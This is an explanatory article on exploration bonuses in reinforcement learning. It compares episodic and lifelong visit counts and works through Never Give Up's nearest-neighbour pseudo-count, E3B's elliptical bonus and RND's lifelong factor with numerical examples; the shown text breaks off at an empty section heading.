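# Episodic and lifelong novelty counts: which one shows what a reinforcement learning agent does not know

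## What are an agent's visit counts, and over what period are they kept?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated house. At each step, the agent receives the environment's current configuration, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) gives the example of a racing game in which the agent receives a negative reward at every time step, so the best policy is the one that reaches the finish line soonest.

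Many agents learn in episodes. An episode is one run from a start state to an end (the car finishes, or the character dies), after which the environment resets but the agent keeps what it has learned. For example, Q-learning is a standard method that estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes a version that sets these estimates at random once, before the first episode. Each new episode returns the agent to a start state but leaves the estimates unchanged. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also carry over, so an agent begins episode 1,001 with weights shaped by the previous 1,000 episodes.

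### The count and its square root

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find out that another is better. One remedy is to keep a visit count, the number of times the agent has reached each state, and to give the agent an extra reward, called an exploration bonus, for reaching states with low counts. The agent then maximises r + αb, where r is the environment's own reward, b is the bonus and α is the weight given to the bonus (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023, *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*). A common choice for b is 1/√N, where N is the state's visit count, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth.

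The square root comes from the standard error of the mean. Suppose an agent estimates some quantity, such as the average reward of an action, from N independent samples, each with standard deviation σ. The variance of their sum is Nσ². The mean is the sum divided by N, so its variance is Nσ²/N², or σ²/N. Its standard deviation, the standard error, is therefore σ/√N, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

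Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a slot machine with several arms to explain how this becomes a rule for exploring. The agent computes each arm's average payoff so far, puts a confidence interval around it, and pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. That upper end can be high because the average payoff is high, or because the agent has pulled the arm so seldom that the interval is still wide, and pulling it makes sense in both cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, half the width of the interval after N samples is √(ln(2/δ)/2N), where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true mean. With δ at 5%, this is 0.27 after 25 samples, 0.14 after 100 and 0.07 after 400.

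Strehl and Littman extended the idea to environments where actions also change the state. They count how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and the simpler of their two algorithms adds β/√N to the estimated value of each state-action pair, where N is the pair's count and β is a constant. They proved that, with high probability, such an agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Their proof labels a pair "known" once the agent has tried it a fixed number of times, which depends on the accuracy required. Their analysis therefore uses counts to define what the agent knows, at least in environments small enough to list.

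*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus stays below a constant divided by N can have this kind of guarantee. A bonus that small shrinks too quickly, so the agent explores too little.

### Counting where nothing repeats

Visit counts are only useful if states recur, and screen images hardly ever do. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the exact count of a screen is "almost always zero", which makes every screen look equally new. In the Atari game Freeway, for instance, a chicken crosses a busy road, and the cars are in different places each time it reaches the other side. They proposed the pseudo-count, an estimated count that generalises across similar states. They train a model to predict which screens turn up, and infer a screen's count from how much the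 model's probability for it rises after one more sighting. In Freeway, the pseudo-count for completed crossings started near zero and grew, on average, in line with the real number. It also stayed below the pseudo-count for the chicken's start position, correctly reflecting that the agent had been there about 140,000 times and had crossed only 1,285 times. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was also wrong, so their order is more reliable than their size. Pseudo-counts still helped exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

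Newer work uses coin flips to get pseudo-counts with less computation. *Count Counts* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both guide the reasoning of language models with a coin-flipping network, which Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each time the agent meets a state, the program draws a new row of random numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them from the state. Because the flips are unpredictable, the network's best output is the average of all the flips so far for that state. The average of N flips has an expected square of 1/N, whose square root is the standard error with σ = 1. The network's squared output therefore shrinks as visits accumulate, and its square root gives the 1/√N bonus. Because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, visiting one state also lowers the bonus for similar states.

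Zhang and colleagues study a search over branching lines of mathematical reasoning, where ordinary visit counts treat two wordings of the same derivation as two unexplored branches. They prove, for a simplified slot-machine problem, that if every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions, counting each version separately multiplies the long-run loss from exploration by about m. Changing only the count to a learned pseudo-count, with the trained models held fixed, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by a moderate 3.79 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B. Any pseudo-count depends on a judgement of what counts as similar, and a poor judgement makes the count misleading over any period.

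### Two periods

Strehl and Littman's agent is never reset, so it has only one count of its visits to each state. An agent trained in episodes has two, one for the current episode and one for all episodes so far.

The episodic count, written n, is the number of times the agent has met a state, or one like it, since the current episode began. The lifelong count, written N, covers all of training, including the current episode. Papers also call it "global" or "inter-episodic". Suppose an agent trains in a building whose layout never changes and passes the same doorway once in each of 1,000 episodes. The counts on arrival, before the program records the current visit, are as follows.

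| Moment | n | N |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the doorway in episode 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It reaches the doorway in episode 2 | 0 | 1 |
| It reaches the doorway in episode 1,001 | 0 | 1,000 |
| It turns round and reaches the doorway again, still in episode 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |
| It reaches a cupboard that it has never met, also in episode 1,001 | 0 | 0 |

With exact counts, the lifelong count N is the sum of the episodic counts n from all episodes, so n can never exceed N. A state that is new to training is therefore also new to the episode, but a state that is new to the episode may have been visited in earlier ones. When the agent first reaches the doorway or the cupboard in episode 1,001, each has n = 0, whatever its N.

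Papers differ in their notation and in how they count. Strehl and Littman write a lowercase n for the lifelong count. Henaff and colleagues write N for the lifelong count and Nₑ for the episodic one. They include the current visit, so a state new to the episode has an episodic count of 1, and 1/√N never divides by zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead add 0.01 to the count to avoid dividing by zero.

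*Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018) describes both a lifelong and an episodic bonus. The lifelong bonus shrinks with the cube root of the visit count, where others use the square root, and converges to zero as training continues. The episodic bonus gives a fixed reward only the first time the agent sees a state in each episode. If the agent passes the doorway once per episode, then in episode 1,001 a lifelong bonus of 1/√N, counting the current visit, is about 0.03, while the episodic bonus is as large as it was in the first episode. The reset was intended to teach the agent to look for places it had not yet been in the current episode, a habit that could carry over to games it had never played.

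A lifelong bonus also shrinks as the agent repeats the same behaviour, so the agent is learning to maximise a reward that keeps changing. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) attributes this to the visit counts, the only part of a count-based reward that changes over time.

### Ignorance, noise and caution

Researchers care about counts largely because a low count is supposed to indicate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more relevant experience. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates both with an agent built to play arcade games. The designer's initial uncertainty about which game the agent will face and how that game works is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next piece is aleatoric, because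 the shape is random even for a player who knows the game perfectly. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a coin of unknown bias. For a fair coin, the standard error of the estimated bias falls from 0.05 after 100 flips to 0.005 after 10,000, but the outcome of the next flip remains just as uncertain.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that certain novelty bonuses may never fade in a noisy environment, however familiar it becomes, and so keep sending the agent back to places it already understands. Plain counts are less prone to this, because a state's count rises with every visit whether or not the state is noisy, but they can still lead an agent to choose noise over information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine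 with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off, and playing with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to probabilities the agent already knows. A count bonus on observations favours the display because it produces a more varied stream, even though the agent learns nothing from that variety. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. This result concerns ideal policies in a constructed example, so it does not show how often trained agents would make the same choice. The agent in the example has only one run, so n and N are equal and changing the period over which visits are counted would not help.

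An agent can also use a novelty measure to avoid the unfamiliar instead of seeking it. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both uses for an uncertainty estimate, which can speed up learning in training and flag the unfamiliar in testing. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) turns the novelty bonus into a penalty. Subtracting the penalty from the recorded rewards would achieve little, since everything in the record is familiar by definition. The paper instead subtracts it from the estimated value of the next action, because the agent might otherwise expect a high return from an untried action. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) bases the penalty on a novelty measure that other researchers had invented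 to encourage exploration.

An agent can also defer, which means handing a decision to a mentor or asking for advice instead of acting on its own policy. The rule that decides when it defers is called a trigger. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, want agents to ask for help in situations unlike any they have experienced before. The mentor then demonstrates what they would do in that state. The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, temporarily gives up control instead. True rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss. After long experience of good rewards, the agent comes to expect more of them, except in novel situations, which an explorer would treat as a possible gain but where this agent can't rule out the loss. If the value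 it predicts drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next action.

Both of these proposals, like Strehl and Littman's, concern an agent with a single continuous history, so they involve no choice between two periods. For an agent that trains in episodes, the designer must decide which of the two counts measures what the agent has yet to learn. Back at the doorway in episode 1,001, a trigger that fires at n = 0 would make the agent stop and call its mentor, as it would have done in every earlier episode. A trigger that fires at N = 0 would let the agent walk through and would stop it only at the cupboard.

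## How does an episodic memory count visits with nearest neighbours?

A lifelong bonus fades as training goes on, so the agent eventually gains nothing extra by returning to a state it has already seen, even if the way to something undiscovered leads through that state. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, regard this as a fundamental limitation of earlier exploration bonuses.

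Stanton and Clune (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Search*, give the example of a locked door at the end of a hallway and a key somewhere else. If the agent explores the hallway thoroughly before it finds the key, the hallway's bonus is gone by the time the agent can use the key there. Being in the hallway with the key is technically a new state with a count of zero, but Stanton and Clune expect a neural network to treat it as the hallway it has already seen. Forgetting can add to the problem. They imagine a cross-shaped maze in which the agent has to swim to go west and climb to go east. The agent learns to swim, uses up the western bonus, then moves east and learns to climb, and by then it may have forgotten how to swim.

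Their remedy was to treat every place as new at the start of each game. They divided the screens of Atari games into tiles, read the character's position from the game's memory, and gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time it touched each tile in that game. They acknowledge that this also rewards the agent for exploring every dead end again in every game.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) measured novelty without reading positions from the game. Their agent stores embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to observations, in an episodic memory that the program wipes at the end of each episode. A network estimates whether the agent could get from each remembered observation to the current one within a few steps. If hardly any of them are that close, the agent earns a bonus and the new embedding goes into the memory. This rule is meant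 to avoid what the paper calls the "couch-potato" problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise finds a television and a remote control in a maze and keeps switching channels forever. Each new picture is only one step away from the last, so it earns little under this rule.

Never Give Up, an agent from DeepMind, also has an episodic memory of embeddings, but uses it to estimate a visit count. (It then multiplies the resulting reward by a factor for lifelong novelty.)

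### An embedding of what the agent controls

A nearest-neighbour count is only as good as the distances between embeddings. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the example of an agent in a busy city. If every change in the picture counted as novelty, the agent could collect rewards by standing still and watching pedestrians and cars go by.

They therefore train the embedding network, f, to help guess the agent's own actions. The network turns two consecutive frames, xₜ and xₜ₊₁, into two vectors, and a small classifier, h, guesses from these which action the agent took in between:

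p(a | xₜ, xₜ₊₁) = h(f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁))

Training adjusts f and h together to make the true action as probable as possible. Pedestrians who walk past regardless of what the agent does don't help predict its action, so training does nothing to preserve them in the embedding. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call the resulting vector the "controllable state". They took the general technique from earlier work by Pathak and colleagues. It is called an inverse dynamics model because it infers the action from its outcome.

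A simple linear classifier, trained to extract facts about Montezuma's Revenge from the embedding, shows what the embedding retains in practice. The classifier recovered the character's position with an error of about 12 units, less than a tenth of the range. This is unsurprising, because the change in position usually reveals the action. The room number isn't needed to guess the action, yet the classifier got it wrong only slightly more than 20% of the time, compared with 96% for random guessing. The count depends on this information about the room. Without it, the same spot in two different rooms would look like one place that the agent had visited twice.

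The number of keys the character holds seems to be represented more weakly. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that the representation is too weak for the agent to properly distinguish having a key from not having one. Stanton and Clune had a similar worry about their hallway. Resetting the count still helps in that case, because the agent is rewarded for visiting the hallway again in the next episode, with or without the key.

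The embedding also depends on the game carrying out the recorded actions. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) used the same episodic reward in a later agent, MEME. They repeated their main experiment with games that ignored the agent's chosen action on a fraction of steps, and average scores fell slightly. They attribute the fall to wrong labels, since on those steps the network was learning to guess actions that had never taken effect. Two consecutive frames may also be too few to show what an action does, as Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues mention.

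### From distances to a reward

The memory is empty at the start of each episode. At every step, the program computes the embedding of the current frame, compares it with the embeddings already in memory to set the reward, and then adds it to the memory. With the settings that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list for Atari games, the comparison works as follows.

1. Find the k = 10 stored embeddings nearest to the current one, and compute the squared distance to each.
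2. Update a running average of these squared distances, and divide each squared distance by it. A result of 1 then means that a neighbour is as far away as neighbours usually are.
3. Subtract the "cluster distance", 0.008, from each result, and replace anything below zero with zero.
4. Turn each result x into a similarity, K = ε/(x + ε), where ε is a small constant, here 0.0001. This formula is called the kernel. It gives 1 for an exact duplicate and almost 0 for a neighbour at the usual distance.
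5. Add up the ten similarities. The sum, ΣK, is the pseudo-count.
6. Set the reward to 1/(√ΣK + c), where c = 0.001 stops the reward from becoming infinite when nothing in the memory is similar.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues based this on Strehl and Littman's bonus of 1/√N. If the kernel gave 1 for exact matches and 0 for everything else, ΣK would equal the episodic count n, for n up to ten. The softer kernel they used also counts very similar frames as repeat visits.

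The paper doesn't work through an example, but its settings are enough to calculate one. Suppose the agent enters a corridor partway through an episode, and its ten nearest neighbours in memory are all at the usual squared distance. Each has x = 1 − 0.008 = 0.992, so its similarity is 0.0001/0.9921, or about 0.0001. The ten similarities add up to a pseudo-count of about 0.001, whose square root is 0.0317. Adding c gives 0.0327, and the reward is 1/0.0327, or about 30.5.

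The agent now walks on and then returns to exactly the same spot. One of the ten neighbours is a duplicate with a similarity of 1, and the other nine still contribute almost nothing, so the reward is about 1.0. The table extends the calculation to more duplicates.

| The ten nearest embeddings in memory | Pseudo-count ΣK | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at the usual distance | 0.001 | 30.5 |
| One duplicate, nine at the usual distance | 1.001 | 1.0 |
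| Two duplicates, eight at the usual distance | 2.001 | 0.71 |
| Five duplicates, five at the usual distance | 5.001 | 0.45 |
| Ten duplicates | 10 | 0.32 |

The reward falls by a factor of about 30 between no duplicates and one, but only by a further factor of about 3 between one and ten. It therefore mostly distinguishes places that are new to the episode from places the agent has already visited during it.

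A neighbour's contribution to the count falls sharply with distance. Because the cluster distance applies to squared distances, any embedding closer than √0.008, or about 9%, of the usual distance counts as an exact duplicate. At 13% of the usual distance, a neighbour counts as only about a hundredth of a visit. The usual distance is a running average from the agent's own recent experience, so if all the distances between embeddings doubled, the rewards would return to their old values once the average caught up. A reward of 30 therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of difference between two frames.

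Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give three different values for the constant ε. In the main text of their paper, they say that they fixed it at 0.001 in all experiments, but their table of settings for Atari lists 0.0001 and their table for a maze experiment lists 0.01. With the other settings unchanged, the reward for a new place with ten neighbours at the usual distance would be about 9.9 with the value in the text, 30.5 with the Atari value and 3.2 with the maze value. The reward for a place with one duplicate is about 1 in every case. Anyone who rebuilds the agent from the main text would therefore give new places about a third as much reward, relative to repeats, as the Atari table implies.

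### Why ten visits look like ten thousand

The program adds up only ten similarities, each at most 1, so the pseudo-count cannot exceed 10 and the reward cannot fall below about 0.32. A spot the agent has visited 10 times in the current episode gets the same reward as one visited 10,000 times, whereas an exact bonus of 1/√n would be 0.32 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

The memory has room for all those visits. It holds 30,000 embeddings and overwrites the oldest when full. Kapturowski and colleagues limit a game to 108,000 frames, and their agent acts once every four frames, so a game produces at most 27,000 embeddings. The program loses the information when it picks out the ten nearest neighbours and ignores the rest.

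The published algorithm also sets the reward to zero if √ΣK + c exceeds 8. With ten neighbours, this quantity can't exceed 3.17, so the rule never applies. It would take at least 64 duplicates among the neighbours to trigger it.

For exploration, the cap probably does little harm. An agent already gets nearly a hundred times more reward for a new place than for one it has visited ten times, so a lower reward for the ten-thousandth visit would hardly change its choice between them. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 30 neighbours, which also changes the cap to the same number. In the game Pitfall!, more neighbours helped slightly, while in Montezuma's Revenge 10 was clearly better than either 5 or 30. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the cap, because the number of neighbours also changes how much the more distant ones add to the sum.

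The cap is a more serious problem if the count is meant to measure how well the agent knows a place. An average of 10,000 independent samples has a standard error about 32 times smaller than an average of 10, but Never Give Up's pseudo-count does not show that difference, even within a single episode.

### What happens without a trained embedding

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the embedding in an environment they call Random Disco Maze. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated maze of 21 by 21 squares. At every step, each piece of wall takes a random colour from a set of five, so the agent is unlikely ever to see the same screen twice. Stepping into a wall ends the episode. The environment gives no reward of its own, and the researchers measured success by the percentage of positions in the maze that the agent visited.

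With the trained embedding, the agent learned to explore any maze of this kind. It followed each branch as far as it could and then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to the nearest part it hadn't explored. This resembles depth-first search, a standard method for covering a maze.

An agent whose embedding network was a random projection, meaning that it kept its random initial weights, did not explore in this way. Neither did a baseline that used random network distillation (RND), a lifelong novelty measure based on how badly a trained network predicts the outputs of a fixed random one. Both agents learned to avoid the walls, since dying would have ended their bonuses, but they could keep earning bonuses by stepping back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made every frame look new. A return to the same square should have produced a near-duplicate in the memory,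 but under the random projection the new colours moved the embedding too far from the old one for the kernel to count the return as a repeat visit.

The maze suits the method because its colours change whatever the agent does, and training the embedding to predict actions removes that kind of variation. The experiment doesn't test distractions that the agent controls, such as Savinov and colleagues' television. Pressing the remote control changes the picture, and the embedding may well retain the picture because it helps to identify the action.

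A trained embedding also isn't always necessary. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that Never Give Up needs a lot of computation and is unstable because it relies heavily on extra networks. Their method uses a fixed random encoder and rewards the agent for visiting states that differ from those of the previous episode. It improved learning on six Atari games, where the screens presumably contain less meaningless variation than a maze with flashing walls.

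### What the reset removes

Emptying the memory has a much larger effect on the count than the cap of ten. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that under the episodic reward, a state "visited thousands of times gives the same intrinsic reward as a completely new state" if the two are equally novel within the current episode. They intended this, because it sends the agent back to familiar places that it may not have fully explored. Yuan and colleagues also say that emptying the memory keeps the reward from vanishing during training.

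In the building from the previous section, the agent would therefore earn about 30.5 for its first visit to the familiar doorway in episode 1,001, if the ten nearest embeddings in memory are at the usual distance. It would earn the same for the never-seen cupboard, however many neighbours the program looked up.

The program doesn't have to empty the memory after every episode. In an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues emptied it only after every third episode, which gives a count between n and N. They also replaced the learned embedding with hand-picked facts from the game's memory, namely the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys. Opening a door in that game uses up a key, so an agent that opens the nearest doors may have no keys left for the ones that lead to the next level. Because the memory still held the earlier episodes, repeating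 the same choice earned less reward, and the agent tried a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes. Its average score rose from about 14,700 in the first episode to about 34,000 in the third. They saw no such variation with the learned embedding, probably because it represents keys so weakly.

An episodic reward also makes the agent's learning problem harder, because the same frame can earn a reward of 30 on one visit and 1 on the next. The agent can't tell which from the frame alone, since the reward depends on where it has already been. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore give the agent its latest novelty reward as an input and use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Stanton and Clune let their agent see the grid of visited tiles, although the agent performed well without the grid.

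### An ellipse in place of neighbours

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed another way to count within an episode, called E3B. It was a response to agents that used exact episodic counts, which fail for the same reason as exact counts of Atari screens. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks, the observation includes a time counter, so no observation repeats within an episode and every exact count is 1.

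One fix is to count only part of the observation. Henaff and colleagues found that an agent that counted only its own positions could solve a MiniHack task with several rooms but failed at one called Freeze. An agent that counted only the game's text messages did the reverse. To avoid choosing by hand, E3B learns an embedding, φ, by predicting actions, as Never Give Up does. Its bonus for the state at step t is

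b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over steps i = 1 to t − 1 of the current episode. The embedding φ(s) is a column of numbers, and ᵀ turns it into a row, so φφᵀ is a square matrix. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a small positive number that ensures C has an inverse. C resets to λI at the start of each episode, which erases all data from the previous episode.

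The connection with counting is easiest to see when there are only a few possible states and the embedding is one-hot, so each state has its own coordinate, which is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. Each visit then adds 1 to that state's entry on the diagonal of C, so the entry equals n + λ, where n is the number of visits to the state this episode. Inverting a diagonal matrix replaces each diagonal entry with its reciprocal, and multiplying by φ on both sides picks out the entry for the current state. The bonus is therefore 1/(n + λ), or roughly 1/n. This shrinks faster than Never Give Up's 1/√n, and there is no cap. With λ = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.1 after 10 visits and 0.0001 after 10,000.

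With learned embeddings, C describes an ellipse fitted to the episode so far. The ellipse is long in directions where the embeddings have varied a lot and short where they have varied little, and an embedding that points in a short direction earns a large bonus. For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, λ is again 0.1, and the agent has produced the vector (1, 0) a hundred times in this episode. C then has 100.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so another (1, 0) would earn 1/100.1, or about 0.01, while (0, 1) would earn 1/0.1, or 10.

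The ellipse can also give a new place a small bonus. Suppose the agent has visited places with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each, and now reaches (0.7, 0.7) for the first time. Both diagonal entries are 100.1, so the bonus is (0.49 + 0.49)/100.1, or about 0.01, as if the agent had been there often. A nearest-neighbour search would find no close match. The embeddings that Henaff and colleagues use typically have between 256 and 1,024 coordinates, so there is far more room for new directions, but the formula still gives a small bonus to a new combination of directions that the episode has already covered well.

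Never Give Up compares each new embedding with everything in its memory, whereas E3B stores a single matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the episode. Inverting that matrix from scratch at every step would be slow, so Henaff and colleagues update the previous inverse using an algebraic identity, which made the program about three times as fast.

Researchers still use E3B as a standard episodic bonus. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) say in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* that E3B approximates a count of the agent's positions within the episode in grid navigation tasks. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find an invisible path, and any step off the path sends it back. Adding E3B raised the success rate from 16% to 56% for an agent with a type of memory network called RetNet, but lowered it from 6% to almost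 zero for an agent with no memory of its own. The task itself requires the agent to remember the path, so the result doesn't show how much of the second agent's failure came from that requirement and how much came from the difficulty of learning from a reward that depends on the past.

Other methods keep the embeddings but use them differently. In *Never Give Up*, a second visit to a state earns a larger reward than a tenth visit. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) drops the count and returns to Savinov and colleagues' idea of measuring how hard a state is to reach. The reward is the learned temporal distance between the current state and the closest state in the episodic memory. One earlier visit therefore brings the reward close to zero, and further visits make no difference.

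*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) introduces RECODE, a method that groups similar embeddings into clusters and keeps a counter for each cluster. RECODE never resets these counters, so they give a lifelong pseudo-count, whereas Never Give Up computes an episodic one, also from embeddings. At the doorway in episode 1,001, the counter would still reflect the earlier visits, provided that the embedding placed them all in the same cluster.

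## How do Never Give Up and Agent57 add novelty over the whole of training?

Never Give Up multiplies its episodic reward by a factor for lifelong novelty, so a place the agent has not visited before in training can earn more reward than one it passes in every episode. The factor comes from random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018).

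### Predicting a random network

RND uses two neural networks. The first, g, keeps its random initial weights forever. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular but are always the same for the same frame. The second, ĝ, trains on the frames the agent meets and learns to reproduce g's output. The measure of novelty is the squared distance between the two outputs:

err(x) = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

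If g turns a frame into (0.4, −0.2) and ĝ predicts (0.3, 0.1), the error is 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error should be low for familiar frames and high for new ones. The program doesn't reset ĝ between episodes, so the error measures lifelong novelty.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained ĝ on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar states, and a second digit, which stood for rarely visited ones. The more examples of the second digit they put in the mixture, the smaller the error on new images of that digit. They also found that ordinary training didn't make ĝ copy g perfectly on every input, which would have made everything seem familiar.

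Some earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for failing to predict the next frame, which attracted it to randomness. Burda and colleagues saw one such agent move back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so no model could reliably predict which room the next frame would show when the agent was near the boundary, and the bonus never ran out. RND's prediction target is fixed for each frame, so this kind of randomness adds nothing to the error. In their final comparison, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, the agent rewarded for failed predictions averaged 400, and the average human score was 4,753.

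Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the answer, a network that can't represent the answer, and training that fails to find it. Only the first reflects ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. RND rules out randomness and an inadequate network because its target is deterministic and its predictor can represent that target, but training can still fall short. They also relate RND to a method that estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among many networks. On that reading, RND's error measures uncertainty about a made-up task, predicting a constant zero. The error depends on which frames the agent has seen, but not on what the agent has learned about rewards or the effects of its actions.

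The error falls only as ĝ trains, so designers can choose how fast novelty fades. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained ĝ on a smaller share of the frames to keep the bonus fading at the same rate. In Never Give Up, ĝ trains on the last 5 frames of each 80-step sequence that the learning program draws from its store of past experience. The speeds that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report imply about 1,600 such frames per second, while 256 copies of the agent together take about 66,600 steps per second, or about 42 steps for every training frame. The RND error may therefore take many visits to change noticeably, whereas the episodic memory records each visit at once.

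Burda and colleagues also use the word "non-episodic", but to mean that the agent's sum of expected future bonuses continues past the end of the game, rather than that novelty is counted over the agent's lifetime. An agent whose sum stops there may avoid a risky jump towards a suspected secret room, although after failing it would only have to spend time playing back to that point. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone found more rooms when their sums continued past the end of the game. The RND error accumulates over all of training in both versions.

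### From an error to a factor between 1 and 5

RND errors have no natural scale, so Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compare each one with the running mean μ and running standard deviation σ of the errors:

α = 1 + (err − μ)/σ

Here α is the lifelong factor, not the weight of an exploration bonus as in the first section. The program raises any α below 1 to 1, lowers any α above 5 to 5, and multiplies the episodic reward by the result:

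novelty reward = episodic reward × min(max(α, 1), 5)

An error equal to the mean gives a factor of 1, and an error four standard deviations above it gives the maximum of 5.

The next table applies the formula to the familiar doorway and the never-seen cupboard in episode 1,001, using the episodic rewards from the previous section. It assumes that the doorway's error is below average and that the cupboard's is large enough to give a factor of 5 on both visits.

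| Visit in episode 1,001 | Episodic reward | Lifelong factor | Novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, first time this episode | 30.5 | 1 | 30.5 |
| Cupboard, first time ever | 30.5 | 5 | 153 |
| Doorway, second time this episode | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cupboard, second time | 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

Lifelong novelty raises the reward for the cupboard, but lifelong familiarity never lowers the reward for the doorway below its episodic value, because the factor has a lower limit of 1. If the factor were 1/√N instead, it would be about 0.03 at the doorway, and the reward would drop from 30.5 to about 1, as if the agent had just been there. Never Give Up is meant to keep sending the agent back to familiar places, so the lower limit makes sense.

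Lifelong novelty can multiply the reward by at most 5, whereas a single earlier visit in the same episode divides it by about 30. So the agent earns about six times as much for its first walk through the familiar doorway as for a second look into the strange cupboard. In early experiments, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that they needed some upper limit on the multiplier to keep training stable in Montezuma's Revenge. Among the limits they compared, the highest worked best in that game, but in Pitfall! a limit of 10 did slightly worse.

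Other combinations do let familiarity reduce the reward. According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, NovelD rewards the agent for a step that increases the RND error, but only on the first visit to a state in each episode. If the errors became low throughout the building, NovelD's reward would shrink towards zero, even for first visits.

### A relative measure

Because α compares an error with the average, it can change while the error stays the same. In an invented example, a frame has an error of 0.005 when the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Its α is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, which the program raises to the minimum of 1. Later, the agent has become familiar with most of the game, and the mean and standard deviation have fallen to 0.002 and 0.001. If ĝ still predicts the frame with an error of 0.005, α is now 1 + 3, or 4, and the reward for a first visit in the episode rises from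 30.5 to 122.

A factor of 1 doesn't mean that the agent knows a place well, because the factor only compares a frame's error with those of the other frames in the average. At the start of training every place is new, but a frame with an average error still gets a factor of 1, the same as a thoroughly familiar frame gets a thousand episodes later.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that the factor will "vanish over time" and leave only the episodic reward. Whether it does depends on how the program computes the running mean and standard deviation of the errors, which they don't specify. If all frames in training counted equally, the large errors of the early episodes would keep the mean high, and later errors would rarely exceed it. If recent frames counted most, the mean and standard deviation would shrink along with the errors, and some frames would always have errors above the mean.

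### Scores with and without RND

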